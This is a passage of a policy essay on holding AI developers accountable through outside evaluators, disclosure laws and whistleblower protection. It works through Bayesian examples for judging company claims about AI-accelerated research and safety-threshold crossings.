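Evaluators also need employees who dare to talk to them. OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. California's SB 53 protects some safety staff who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, but does not clearly protect someone who speaks to a private evaluator.

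Outside review can change what a company publishes. METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report and expected the company to revise the public version. METR published both its original review and an updated one so that readers could see the differences.

### Laws that would produce evidence

Jones and Sunderland note that technology companies control the data that researchers need to study them, an advantage the tobacco industry lacked. Casper and colleagues propose 15 regulatory goals for getting more of this data. Governments could set up institutes to study AI risks and require developers to register their most advanced models. Developers would have to document each model's abilities, computing power and security, assess its risks, commission an independent assessment, and report serious incidents. The authorities would see the full documents, and the public would see redacted versions.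 Other goals include protecting whistleblowers, labelling AI-generated content, and letting courts compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors.

Casper and colleagues expect the documents to change behaviour as well as inform officials. A company that must write down a danger, knowing that a judge may read about it, has a reason to deal with it. Without that duty, a company is safer writing nothing, because written discussion of a risk can help it lose a lawsuit, as happened in *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a case about the Ford Pinto's fuel system.

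In February 2025 they checked seven jurisdictions against their list. The European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 measures, and the United States only one, a government AI institute. None let courts compare documents between developers. SB 53 has since added several of the measures for large developers in California, including some whistleblower protection. It does not require an independent audit, but these developers must say to what extent they used outside evaluators.

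The most obvious objection to disclosure is that it could help criminals and competitors. Anthropic gives this reason for not publishing everything, and mentions computing power and training as commercially sensitive. Giving only officials the unredacted version reduces the problem, but officials can leak secrets or later take jobs with a competitor. Casper and colleagues also answer two other objections, saying that paperwork costs far less than a ban, and that if the evidence later leads to stricter rules, it will be because the evidence persuaded people.

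Companies could also satisfy a disclosure rule without telling readers much. Anthropic's August report, for example, put its acceleration below a factor of 2 without giving the figure. A rule that only required companies to report whether they had crossed a threshold would allow this, so a better one would require the estimate, its margin of error and the method. Lawmakers would first have to decide what counts as AI-driven self-improvement, a question that Lorica raises. Comparing documents in court has a similar weakness, because each developer looks normal if all of them do equally little. The five cigarette makers who agreed on a joint position in 1953 would have passed that comparison.

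Birhane and colleagues are less confident that officials will use the information well. They warn that efforts to hold tobacco, drug and oil companies accountable have often fallen short, and that safeguards are hard to introduce once an industry has influence over its regulators. They cite recommendations to consult a wider range of people, open up the policy process, and make rules for contact between officials and industry binding. Where capture has already begun, they recommend public campaigns, strategic lawsuits, investigative journalism and independent audits. One review they cite found strong evidence that climate activism can shift public opinion and media coverage, but only moderate evidence that it influences voting.

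### How to weigh a claim

Until such rules exist, outsiders have to judge companies by what those companies choose to say. They can weigh a claim by asking how likely the company would have been to make it if it were false.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI is greatly speeding up research at a company. Among 1,000 such companies, AI would be doing this at 200. If 90 percent of those 200 and 60 percent of the other 800 tell investors that AI is greatly speeding up their research, 180 claims are true and 480 are false. The chance that any one claim is true is 180 out of 660, or about 27 percent. Hearing the claim raises the outsider's estimate by only about 7 percentage points, because most companies without the speedup make the claim too.

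Now suppose each company must report whether it has crossed a safety threshold for acceleration. Half of the 200 companies with a real acceleration report a crossing, and so do 2 percent of the 800 without one. That makes 100 true reports and 16 false ones, so a report of a crossing raises the outsider's belief that the acceleration is real from 20 percent to about 86 percent. A report of no crossing lowers it only to about 11 percent, because 100 companies with a real acceleration make that report, as do 784 without one.

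In general, if a company would make a statement with probability *t* when AI is greatly speeding up its research and *f* when it isn't, a belief of *p* becomes

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The numbers in the table are illustrative. The last two rows change one assumption each.

| What the company says | Chance it says so if AI is greatly speeding up research | Chance it says so if not | Belief, starting from 20% |
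|---|---|---|---|
| Tells investors that research is accelerating | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Reports crossing the threshold | 50% | 2% | 86% |
| Reports not crossing it | 50% | 98% | 11% |
| Reports crossing it, when the news also attracts investors | 50% | 20% | 38% |
| Reports not crossing it, when outsiders would expose most false denials | 5% | 98% | 1% |

The starting figure should come from evidence that predates the company's statement, and experts disagree about it. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, while Mowshowitz himself had already expected a much larger one. With a starting figure of 50 percent instead, the claim to investors would raise the belief to 60 percent.

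Past claims to investors would help set the 60 percent figure. Google's 2024 figure for AI-written code and Meta's 2025 remark about self-improving systems both date from the period that METR uses as its baseline for normal progress at Anthropic. This suggests that companies make such claims even without a large acceleration, although METR did not measure progress at Google or Meta, and neither company claimed that research had doubled in speed.

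The 50 percent figure depends on how often a company notices and admits a crossing. Anthropic has admitted that it noticed one acceleration late, and METR thought the company's August denial might already have been wrong. One uncertain case isn't enough to determine the figure, but it is a reason to keep it well below 100 percent.

The 2 percent figure is the hardest to defend, because Anthropic's policy also counts progress that the company only expects, and because Anthropic announced the crossing in a share prospectus, where investors might welcome the news. If 20 percent of companies without a great acceleration would make the same announcement, the belief rises only to 38 percent. Later measurements could show which figure is closer to the truth. If Anthropic's pace of progress fell back in 2027, its announcement would look like a false alarm.

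The last row shows what an embedded evaluator could add. If evaluators had enough access to expose most false denials, companies would make fewer of them, and a report of no crossing would reduce the belief that one had occurred to about 1 percent. An honest company would benefit because people would have more reason to believe its denials.

Separate statements count as separate evidence only if they rest on different information. Suppose METR would report a doubling 70 percent of the time if AI is greatly speeding up research, and 10 percent of the time if it isn't. METR's report alone would raise an outsider's belief in the speedup from 20 to 64 percent, and an independent report from the company that it had crossed its threshold would raise it to about 98 percent. But METR worked from Anthropic's data, and Anthropic announced the crossing five days after METR published. Cotra (2026), in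 *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, agreed that the company had crossed its threshold, but she relied on METR's redacted public report, so her agreement adds little evidence.

An outsider can ask the same question without any numbers. OpenAI had no commercial reason to overstate the number of incidents to California's investigators, and misleading them would have been risky. Its figure of more than 80 is therefore more credible than a general assurance that its safeguards work, which it would probably give whether or not they did.
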